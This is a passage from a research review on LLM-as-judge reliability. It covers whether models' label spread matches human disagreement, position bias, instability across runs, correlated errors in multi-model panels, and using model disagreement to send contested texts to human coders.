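| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
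| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.36, means that one ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variance in the other. Wang and colleagues suspected that the zeros for complexity and verbosity came from their prompt, because the judge rated all five qualities in one reply and its earlier ratings might have determined the later ones. But the average spread of its ratings was similar for all five qualities. For complexity and verbosity, the judge was uncertain about different answers from the ones that divided people.

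For pairs of HelpSteer2 answers, they found no correlation between the judge's variance and human disagreement, and the judge was severely biased towards answers in one position. The lack of correlation agrees with the low figures Ni and colleagues report for the same kind of data.

The judge's distribution still held some information about how people's ratings were distributed. For helpfulness, the distance between GPT-4o's full distribution and the raters' was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.22 when Wang and colleagues kept only GPT-4o's most probable score. On MT-Bench, using the full distribution brought little improvement.

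Some of the spread comes from a preference for round numbers. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99 after an explanation, it gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and each neighbouring number only 0.002. The resulting distribution has many separate peaks, which a researcher could mistake for groups with opposing opinions.

### Twenty-eight emotions

A larger set of labels gives a judge more ways to differ from people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used all 28 GoEmotions categories, from admiration to neutral, on 2,000 Reddit comments. Each of four models labeled every comment ten times at each of four temperatures. The study then compared the entropy of the models' labels with the entropy of the human raters' labels.

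| Model | Rank correlation of entropies | Divergence from raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa, fitted to GoEmotions | 0.47 | 0.30 |

*Divergence is Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance used for ChaosNLI. Lower is better.*

The correlations are weak, and the choice of comments probably inflates them. Raters agreed completely or not at all on half of the sampled comments but on only a fifth of the full dataset, and such extremes are easier to tell apart. The fitted classifier may have had another advantage, because it learned from the GoEmotions training set and the 2,000 comments came from the same corpus. But Ni and colleagues kept their training and test items separate, and their fitted classifiers also beat the language models on emotions.

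GPT-5.4-mini, the only model from 2026 in these three comparisons, was only slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on both measures. One small model is weak evidence about the newest judges, but this result gives no reason to think that progress in general ability has made judges' spread match people's.

Inoshita and colleagues also tested the effect of temperature directly. Raising it from 0 to 1 brought every model closer to the raters' proportions. Qwen3-8B improved the most, from a divergence of 0.55 to 0.45, and GPT-5.4-mini the least, from 0.58 to 0.55. The correlation of entropies rose from 0.11 to 0.21 for Qwen3-8B but stayed at about 0.21 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini's labels varied more at the higher temperature, but the extra variation wasn't concentrated on the comments that divided people.

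A judge at temperature 0 still has some spread to correlate because the prompt told the models to select every emotion that applied, so a single reply could contain several labels. The entropy therefore reflects both how often the judge changed its answer and how many emotions it found in the comment. A reply that lists both amusement and annoyance is closer to one rater with mixed impressions than to two raters who disagree.

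Much of the gap was unrelated to disagreement among the raters. On comments where all raters chose the same emotion, the language models' divergence from them was between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the fitted classifier. Three of the four models used "disapproval" far more often than people did, by 16 to 27 percentage points. The models did best on emotions that people tend to name outright. Across comments, the correlation between the share of model answers and the share of raters choosing an emotion was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but 0.10 to 0.15 for approval, which a reader often has to infer from the situation. A later section covers the corrections that Inoshita and colleagues applied to these biases.

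### Answer order and wording

Suppose a judge always prefers the answer it reads first. Its votes will be unanimous if the researcher keeps the answers in the same order, but will split about 50/50 if the researcher shuffles them between runs. Neither result depends on what people think of the answers.

Real judges have milder versions of this bias. In Yagubyan's experiment, which shuffled the order, the answer shown first won the majority of GPT-4o-mini's runs on 21 of 29 questions. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would then choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62.5% of the time, yet both almost always repeated their verdicts when the prompt stayed the same. If the order had been fixed, their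 consistency across runs would have suggested settled judgments.

Newer and larger judges were usually less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly balanced, at 50.4%, but GPT-5.4 chose one position 58% of the time. A balanced total can hide changes on single items, because a judge may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

Order or some other feature of the prompt may also matter more than temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how inconsistently two Qwen3 models compared the same pairs of answers. On a difficult set of questions, the smaller model's instability was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9, while the larger model's rose only from 0.405 to 0.415. Random sampling probably didn't cause most of this instability, since a temperature of 0.1 removes nearly all of the randomness.

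Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning can also change the majority verdict, as it did in a quarter of the cases Yagubyan tested. Varying the prompt can widen the spread of votes, but the added variation measures sensitivity to phrasing.

Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately. The average gap between two competing answers was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, although the judges still picked winners when told to choose. A near-even vote may therefore mean that the judge rates the answers almost equally, whereas people can split evenly because they have strong preferences that conflict.

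### Instability from one run to the next

Verdicts change between runs even when the order and wording are fixed. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each and measured each model's agreement across its runs using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On 761 MT-Bench comparisons, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the comparisons.

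Agreement between different people on those comparisons was 0.48, so for two of the judges, repeated answers disagreed about as much as different people's answers did. But these averages could be similar even if the judges' answers varied on different items from the ones people disagreed about.

Their results for summaries suggest that this does happen, at least between criteria. Expert raters agreed least about relevance (alpha of 0.40) and more about fluency (0.59). Haldar and Hockenmaier found the DeepSeek and Qwen judges very inconsistent on fluency but highly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy. The measure could explain part of this, because alpha falls when nearly all summaries receive the same score.

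Some variation remains even at temperature 0, because small numerical differences in how a provider's computers process a request can change the output. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 pairs. On the other ten, two runs chosen at random disagreed 32% of the time. A developer who flagged those ten pairs as contested would be relying on variation that comes from the computing process. The pairs may well be close calls for the judge, but the pilot had no human votes to show whether people would find them close too.

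Repeated votes are more useful for finding the right answer than for measuring disagreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier had the same three judges decide whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. A majority vote over three runs raised average accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. Turning sampling off lowered accuracy slightly for all three. Ni and colleagues also got better majority predictions from sampling.

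But voting can only remove variation around the judge's own opinion. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems for which people had a clear overall preference. It measured how many verdicts were needed to identify the system people preferred with 95% reliability. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed no more than 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, whereas eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. These two judges varied less than individual people, so their vote shares would have made human opinion look more one-sided than it was. Three other judges did not reliably identify the preferred system at any sample size tested on 6, 8 and 16 of the pairs, respectively. On those pairs, the judge either was too close to an even split or preferred the other system. When it preferred the other system, more votes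 would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

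## Nine models voting on the same items

A panel of different models might match people's disagreements better than one model sampled repeatedly, because models from different companies might read an ambiguous sentence differently, as people do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli used nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model voted once, at temperature 0, on 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. Kohli drew equal numbers of items from those that divided people least, moderately and most. The study mainly tested whether a panel is more reliable than one model, but its votes can also be used to compare the panel's disagreements with people's.

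### Why a majority vote needs independent voters

The case for panels goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are each right more often than not, and err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. With two options, nine independent voters who are each right 68% of the time produce a correct majority about 87% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 68% of the time.

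*Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, points out that such theorems also assume one option is objectively correct. That assumption is hard to defend for a sentence pair that splits people 50/50. Kohli counts a label as correct if most of the 100 raters chose it, and as an error otherwise.

Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another at each level of human disagreement, then simulated how judges with those error rates would perform if they voted independently.

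| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes from nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

The panel did no better than its best member, although a developer would need human labels to know which member that was. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and those that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated judges.

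### The effective number of votes

The last row of the table converts the correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent judges. Score each judge 1 on an item if it errs and 0 if it doesn't. Let v be the variance of one judge's errors across items and c the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the average over k judges combines k variances with k(k − 1) covariances:

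[kv + k(k − 1)cv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)c] / k

The average over n independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)c]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the same derivation, and survey statisticians have long used the formula for people sampled in clusters. For the nine judges on MNLI, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. If two judges are each wrong on a third of the items, a correlation of 0.391 means they are both wrong on 20% of items, compared with 11% if their errors were independent.

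As the panel grows, the number of effective votes, n, approaches 1/c, about 2.6 here. Five of the nine judges already provide 1.96 effective votes on average. This ceiling holds only if new judges share errors as much as the existing ones do, so adding a sufficiently different model could raise it.

The figure stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 with different wording, a different label order and a temperature of 0.5. It fell to 1.94 when the judges reasoned in writing. The overlap did not come mainly from models with the same maker. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

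Newer models may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of chatbot answers where the better answer was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Six leading models were worth 1.9 votes, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8.

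However, a panel with more effective votes isn't always more accurate. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3% of the pairs, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 judges was worth only about 2.6 votes but still outperformed each of its members, which Kohli's panel did not. Majority accuracy depends not only on how much the judges' errors overlap, which the formula measures, but also on how often they err and on which items.

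### Errors that many people share

Kohli reports that human raters reach 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on αNLI, roughly twice the models' figures, and suggests that the shortfall is specific to AI judges. However, these human raters were simulated. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled human proportions, so the simulated raters have no individual habits, and there are ten of them compared with nine models. For nine simulated raters, the formula gives about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9, which are still higher than the models' figures.

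The simulated raters' own scores are surprisingly low. The formula counts ten of them as four to six, even though their labels are independent by construction once the item is fixed. This happens because a vote against the majority counts as an error. Suppose people are unanimous on half the items and split 60/40 on the rest, and each of nine voters copies a randomly chosen person. The voters never err on the unanimous items and err 40% of the time on the divided ones. Their errors therefore fall on the same items, with a correlation of 0.25, and the formula counts the nine voters as three, even though no nine-vote panel could represent these people more faithfully on average.

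The simulated raters' scores imply error correlations of about 0.08 on MNLI, 0.12 on SNLI and 0.16 on αNLI. The MNLI figure is a fifth of the models' correlation on that dataset, and the αNLI figure is half, so disagreement among humans explains a good part of the models' overlap on αNLI but much less of it on MNLI.

On MNLI, all nine judges missed the majority label on 51 items. If they had voted independently, we would expect fewer than one such item. Of the 51, 36 came from the most divided third, and on average 35% of raters had chosen the panel's answer. Many of these shared errors were interpretations that a sizeable minority of people also held.

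But not all of them were. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of raters agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The judges also overused "contradiction", which was the majority label for 16.5% of items but about half of the panel's answers on the 51 items the panel got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds overlapping errors even between two different kinds of judge, and lists rater disagreement as one of several possible causes that its data can't separate.

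Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested the definition directly with 32 newer models on the same three datasets. They measured how each judge's label differed from the raters' full proportions instead of from the majority label. Under this definition, voters who copy random people count as almost fully independent. The researchers then asked how many such voters would show as much variety as the panel.

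| Judges compared with | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Full human proportions | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The change raised the panel's effective size by at least half, so Kohli's definition probably overstates how similar the models are. But even the higher figures are small for a panel of 32.

### How close the panel comes to people's proportions

Variety in the models' votes is only useful here if it matches the variety in people's labels. Kohli also measured the total variation distance between the nine votes and the 100 human labels on MNLI, a comparison that doesn't require a correct answer. The distance averaged 0.192 on the third of items that people agreed on most, 0.261 on the middle third and 0.345 on the most divided third. Kohli takes the increase as a sign that the judges converge on one label where people choose different ones.

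The small sample of nine votes can explain some of the increase. Nine votes drawn at random from an 80/20 split differ from it by 0.11 on average, and nine drawn from a 50/30/20 split differ by 0.18. Even an ideal panel would therefore do worse on divided items, and sampling error could account for about half of the observed increase. But the gap of 0.345 on divided items is nearly twice what sampling error alone would produce.

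The judges disagreed with one another on 681 of the 1,000 items, so lack of variation was not the main problem either. But they often disagreed on different items from the ones that divided people. The rank correlation between the panel's entropy and the raters' was 0.30, only slightly better than most of the single-judge figures in the previous section, although the datasets differ. The result may not hold for every kind of text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which a later section covers, thirteen models disagreed much more on political texts that divided people.

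Li and colleagues express the panel's closeness to people's proportions as a number of raters. If h_c is the share of people who choose label c, the proportions among m randomly chosen people have an expected squared error of

(1 − Σ h_c²) / m

A panel of models is as accurate as m people if polling m people gives the same error, averaged over items. Polling 32 models was as accurate as asking 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on αNLI. Adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

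They repeated the test with another panel of 32 on 1,000 online comments that at least 50 people had each rated as toxic or not. That panel was worth 1.5 people. This result is more worrying for anyone who hopes to find contested comments by polling models, because toxicity is closer to value conflict than sentence reading is. However, the two panels had different members, and the researchers chose the comments to cover all levels of human disagreement.

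By comparison, Kohli's companion paper, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), found that about ten human labels per ChaosNLI item gave most of the benefit when training a classifier to match the proportion of people who chose each label. Training it to rank items by how much they divide people took 20 to 50 labels per item.

Changing which models were on the panel helped more than adding models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with models that were less accurate but also less similar to the others. This increased the number of people the panel was equivalent to by 11% to 33% and slightly raised its accuracy. Because they chose and tested the panels on the same items, the gain on new items might be smaller.

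### What unanimity is worth

All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items. The panel's answer matched the raters' majority label on 90.9% of these items and 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity is therefore a useful sign that the panel has found the majority label, but it would be a far stronger sign if the judges were independent, because they would then be wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous items.

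The 90.9% is a share of items, not of people, so the panel counts as right even where raters preferred its answer by only 51 to 49. A developer who skips human review whenever the nine models agree would miss such close splits, as well as the 29 items on which all nine chose a label other than the raters' most common choice.

### Agreeing with each other more than with people

Sentence pairs have only two or three labels, but *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied scores for open-ended answers in Indian languages. In one part, five models and three people each scored 1,182 answers to everyday, health and financial questions. The table gives the average correlation between two sets of scores.

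| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Mukherjee and colleagues treat task quality as objective, because a reader can check whether an answer meets the stated requirements, and the other two criteria as subjective. Hallucinations, meaning invented facts, are an odd fit for the subjective group. On the subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Judged only by their agreement with each other, they would have seemed as good as human raters.

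Averaging more judges narrowed the gap with a human rater but did not close it. For linguistic acceptability, one judge's correlation with the mean of two human raters was about 0.25, and the average of all five judges reached 0.38 (the study reports angles, which convert directly into correlations). Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that adding more similar judges would raise this to at most about 0.40, compared with 0.43 for the third human rater. For hallucinations, the estimated limit was 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the human rater. These margins are too small to rule out that a large panel could match one person, but it would take a large panel to come close, which fits Li and colleagues' result for toxic comments.

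The study also reports that judges had only 69% to 78% of people's "spread" on these criteria. This percentage is the standard deviation of one judge's scores across different answers, divided by the same figure for one person. A low ratio means the judge uses less of the scale. The ratio doesn't measure how much several judgments of the same answer differ, so it isn't evidence that AI judges understate human disagreement.

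### Tastes that judges share

Models may disagree about which answer is better because they assess the answers' qualities differently, or because they agree on those qualities but weight them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer and, in separate prompts, compared the two on 87 attributes such as clarity, warmth and correctness.

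Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, 8 judges preferred one home-workout plan and 11 preferred the other. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful. (Cao and colleagues had left out two small models that mostly chose whichever answer came second.)

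They then fitted a set of weights for each judge to predict its choices from the attributes. The weights were stable within each judge, but their average correlation between judges was only 0.61. When fitted to a common set of attribute judgments, all 19 judges gave positive weight to correctness and to the quality of an answer's strategy, but their weights otherwise varied. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

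A split in a panel can therefore resemble a difference in taste between people. However, the 85.9% figure is weaker evidence of shared perception than it appears, because it includes only comparisons on which both judges gave the same answer in both presentation orders. When the judges preferred different winners, about a fifth of comparisons met this condition. Without this filter, judges agreed no more often on attributes (76.5%) than on winners (76.7%). They also agreed less on some of the attributes that mattered most, such as factual accuracy.

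It is also unclear whether people disagree about the same items as the models. Cao and colleagues asked seven people about 21 pairs that had divided the models, and any two of them agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time on average. Everyone agreed on two control pairs. This suggests some overlap, but the researchers picked the pairs by hand, and two controls are too few for a reliable comparison.

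A larger test shows that the models' priorities differ from those behind existing labels, which came from people, other models and benchmark designers. Refitting only the weights to those labels, while keeping each judge's attribute judgments, raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, with gains for all 21 judges. If every model in a panel puts more weight on detail than many people do, the panel will agree on a long answer that readers disagree about. That agreement would look like a reason for confidence if the panel were used to provide rewards in training, which a later section discusses.

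## Thirteen models and three coders on political texts

The best evidence that AI judges disagree about the same items as people comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published studies. For each study, they chose one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 texts at random. The three researchers served as the human raters, or "coders", and labelled all 1,400 texts without discussing them. Thirteen models labelled the same texts. They ranged from Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026. Coders and models followed the same codebook, a written definition of the category with rules for applying it.

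The coders' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.87 for attacks on opponents to −0.02, about chance level, for emotive language in parliament. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same twelve models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with the coders.

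### Where the models disagreed

If a share p of the models answers yes to a text, their Gini impurity is

2p(1 − p)

This is the chance that two random draws from the panel's answers differ. It equals twice the variance used in earlier sections, so it is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly. With 13 models, it is 0.14 when one model differs from the rest and 0.26 when two do.

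| Average Gini impurity of the 13 models | Coders unanimous | Coders split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher coder agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven studies with lower coder agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed about three times as much on the texts that divided the coders as on the other texts. On the texts that divided the coders, the models' disagreement was close to what two dissenters out of 13 would produce.

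Nakamura and colleagues also compared the models with one coder at a time. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched that coder on 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when those two disagreed. This drop is weaker evidence, because nobody can reliably predict a third person's label on a text that divides people. Models that never changed their answers and never disagreed with each other would show a similar drop.

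Running the same model repeatedly helped identify the texts that divided the coders for only three of the seven models tested. Over ten runs at a temperature of 1, GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the divided texts and 11% of the rest. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B also changed their answers more often on divided texts. For the other four models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma 3 27B changed its answer on only 2% of the divided texts.

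Varying the prompt worked more consistently. The researchers switched six parts of the prompt on and off, which gave 64 versions. For six of the seven models, the answers varied more across versions on the texts that divided the coders. Mistral 7B was again the exception.

### Checks on the coders and the panel

The three coders wrote the paper, so they had a stake in the result, and all were doctoral students with similar training. They therefore recruited five subject specialists to label 20 texts from one of two studies. Ten were the texts the models agreed on most, and ten were those they agreed on least. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% on the second ten, where random guessing would give 50%.

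A further check used labels that other researchers' coders had assigned in two earlier projects, along with the original codebooks. The models' Gini impurity was higher on texts that had divided those coders, at 0.36 against 0.28 in one project and 0.30 against 0.16 in the other. The first difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both were only about 60% as large as the differences based on the three authors' own labels for the same texts. The pattern therefore seems real, but the main results may overstate it. (The comparison is rough, because a split means something different among four or six coders than among three.)

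Three coders also measure disagreement coarsely. They will sometimes all agree on a text that divides the public, so a contested text is counted as clear. The opposite mistake is also common. If each coder slips on 5% of texts, the three will appear divided on 14% of clear texts. Both mistakes mix the two groups, which would usually make the difference between them look smaller than it is.

For a finer measure of human disagreement, the researchers had 165 crowd workers label 20 texts per study, with at least ten workers per text. The texts were again chosen from those on which the models agreed most and least. The Gini impurity of the workers' labels averaged 0.24 on the high-agreement texts and 0.38 on the low-agreement texts.

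Gini impurity is twice the variance, so its correlation between models and crowd workers equals the variance correlation that Ni and colleagues used. The published regression implies a correlation of about 0.4. That is higher than the figures in earlier sections for repeated votes or Kohli's panel, but choosing texts from the two extremes probably inflated it. The relationship was almost as strong among texts from the same study, so differences in difficulty between studies don't fully explain it.

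Carelessness among the crowd workers probably weakened the correlation. Their Gini impurity of 0.24 corresponds to a minority of about 14%, which is high for texts on which specialists nearly always agreed. They also agreed with the coders less than the models did on these texts, with an average alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.33.

The panel's composition is harder to assess. Five of its 13 models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and some of the disagreement may come from small models failing on texts that larger ones handle easily. Nakamura and colleagues advise excluding any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. A panel of only strong models would fail less often in this way, but it might also miss more of the texts that people disagree about, because leading models' errors overlap strongly.

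### Better rules and the kind of disagreement they remove

One of the 14 tasks was to decide whether advice to American presidents during Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The coders' alpha was 0.27, so the researchers wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases. When the coders labelled the texts again, their alpha rose to 0.64, and several models had an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with them. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, perhaps because the new rules were longer and more complicated.

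The coders were relabelling texts they had already seen, under rules their own team had written, so their agreement might have risen anyway. The crowd experiment is more convincing because it assigned workers to the old or new codebook at random. On the same 20 texts, the Gini impurity of the workers' labels was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their agreement with the coders was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with the new one, a difference that could be chance.

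If clearer rules remove a disagreement, it probably came from ambiguity in the old rules. In one contested speech, a representative of the Maldives said that environmental damage was "seriously threatening the very survival of our people". The coders had to decide whether a threat to survival makes climate change a security issue when the speaker never mentions security. Another line in the codebook could settle that. General features of the text, such as rare words, negation and hedging, were poor predictors of which texts would divide coders or models. Disagreement seems to depend on how a particular passage fits a particular rule.

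The study therefore contains little evidence about value conflict. The coders had to apply a shared definition and could not express their own political preferences. People who want opposite gun laws can still agree on whether a letter to a newspaper discusses gun control. A panel of models that finds texts where the coding rules are unclear may be much worse at finding texts that people understand the same way but judge by different values.

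### "Hard to say" in legal opinions

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to values in its subject, though not in its rating task. The researchers collected 220 US Supreme Court opinions, half of them majority opinions and half dissents. Three law-trained raters answered 14 questions about each, such as whether its reasoning favours strict rules or real-world consequences. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". On average, two raters gave the same answer 69% of the time.

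Ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered the same questions. Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the raters split 2–1 than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers. These results measure the uncertainty each model expresses in a single answer, whereas the political study measured disagreement across a panel.

The pattern results partly from having only three answer options. When three coders all give different answers, one of them must have chosen "hard to say", so a third of the human labels in that group indicate the same doubt as the models' answers. Some opinions contain little evidence on a question, and a model that answers "hard to say" for that reason will agree with the coder who chose it. Zheng and colleagues had also told the models to choose that option when the evidence was missing or evenly balanced.

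Raters agreed least on whether the law should treat everyone the same or correct group disadvantages, and on whether an opinion leaned conservative or liberal. The models also agreed with the raters relatively little on these questions. But the raters were judging which values an opinion expressed, so their disagreements were about interpretation. Two raters who read an opinion the same way could give the same answer even if one admired its reasoning and the other detested it.

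The models chose "hard to say" more often when people disagreed more, but they chose it too often for its frequency to measure how many people were unsure. For seven of the ten, the most common mismatch was a model choosing "hard to say" where a rater had chosen a side.

### Ranking texts without matching shares

The political study has a similar problem with levels. Its published averages let readers compare the rate of disagreement between two coders with the rate between two models.

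| | Two coders disagree | Two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher coder agreement | 13% | 12% |
| Seven studies with lower coder agreement | 25% | 15% |

Disagreement among coders was nearly twice as high in the second group of studies as in the first, while disagreement among models was only about a third higher. Some of the coders' extra disagreement may have been carelessness. Even so, estimates based on the model panel would have been much too low for how often people disagreed on the harder tasks.

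Models may also disagree less than people do about safety labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of items in BeaverTails, a dataset for judging whether chatbot answers are harmful. It cites earlier work that found models disagreed less than people on safety tasks, and infers that relabelling with different people would probably change a larger share of the labels.

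A simple example shows how a panel of models can identify the texts people disagree about but misjudge what share of people would answer yes. Suppose each person answers yes when a text's emotiveness exceeds their own threshold. People's thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The models' thresholds have the same average but vary half as much, perhaps because the models learned from similar data.

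| Text's distance above the average threshold | People answering yes | Models answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% |
| 1 | 84% | 98% |

The models and the coders rank the texts in the same order by how contested they are, but the share holding the minority view is half as large among the models as among the coders on the second text, and close to zero among the models on the third.

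The ranking also fails if the models' average threshold differs from people's. If it is 1 point higher, only 2% of models accept a text that divides people evenly, while the models split evenly on a text that 84% of people accept. A developer would then send the wrong text for review.

Differences in instructions could explain part of the conflict between the political study and earlier results. Nakamura and colleagues gave people and models the same codebook, which should bring their thresholds for applying a label closer together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the models received the labels without definitions. Their overuse of "contradiction", like the overuse of "disapproval" that Inoshita and colleagues found, suggests a misplaced threshold. Confirming this explanation would require an experiment that changed only the instructions.

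The choice of items probably matters too. The political texts were random samples that included many easy cases, such as speeches unrelated to the topic. Most of the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI had already divided five raters. Separating clear texts from contested ones is easier than ranking texts that are all somewhat contested.

The results also conflict less than they appear to. A threefold difference between group averages is compatible with a correlation of only 0.30, the figure for Kohli's panel, because texts within each group can vary widely.

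### Sending contested texts to people

A rough ranking is enough to decide which texts people should look at first. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers label a small random sample by hand, improve the codebook, then run several models and review the texts on which the models disagree. The random sample is important because disagreement can't reveal a text that all the models misread in the same way.

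He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested a similar approach on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Six models from different companies used an early codebook to assign one of 30 labels to each of 6,595 remarks by tutors. Two experts then labelled 60 contested remarks each and explained their choices, which took a little under three hours. Another model used their explanations to rewrite the codebook.

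The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other remarks and comparing their combined labels with the experts' agreed labels. Accuracy was 53.4% with the early codebook, 57.8% with one that the experts had revised over six months, and 64.9% with the new one. When the experts instead checked revisions proposed by a model, accuracy was at most 53.7%.

The experts had already spent six months studying the data and knew the task well when they wrote their explanations, so these figures don't show that three hours of work can replace those months. He and colleagues also did not compare contested remarks with randomly chosen ones, so some of the gain may have come simply from having experts explain their labels. The test used labels on which the experts had reached agreement, so it measured whether the flags helped the models find the right answer, not whether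 the flags identified lasting disagreements. A later section covers Lail's proposal to choose items for experts based on the judge's estimated ignorance instead.

Some texts will remain ambiguous after every revision. Instead of forcing each of these into a category, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for the share of texts in a category. The lower bound is the share if every ambiguous text is counted as a no, and the upper bound is the share if every one is counted as a yes. If 300 of 1,000 speeches clearly belong and 120 are ambiguous, the share is between 30% and 42%.

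Finding every ambiguous text by hand would be too expensive in a large collection, so the models' disagreements provide a first estimate, which people correct using a random sample. For each text i, let Â_i be 1 if the models' disagreement flags it as ambiguous and A_i be 1 if people judge it ambiguous. S_i is 1 if the text is in the sample, and π is the chance of being sampled. The corrected value is

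Â_i + (S_i / π)(A_i − Â_i)

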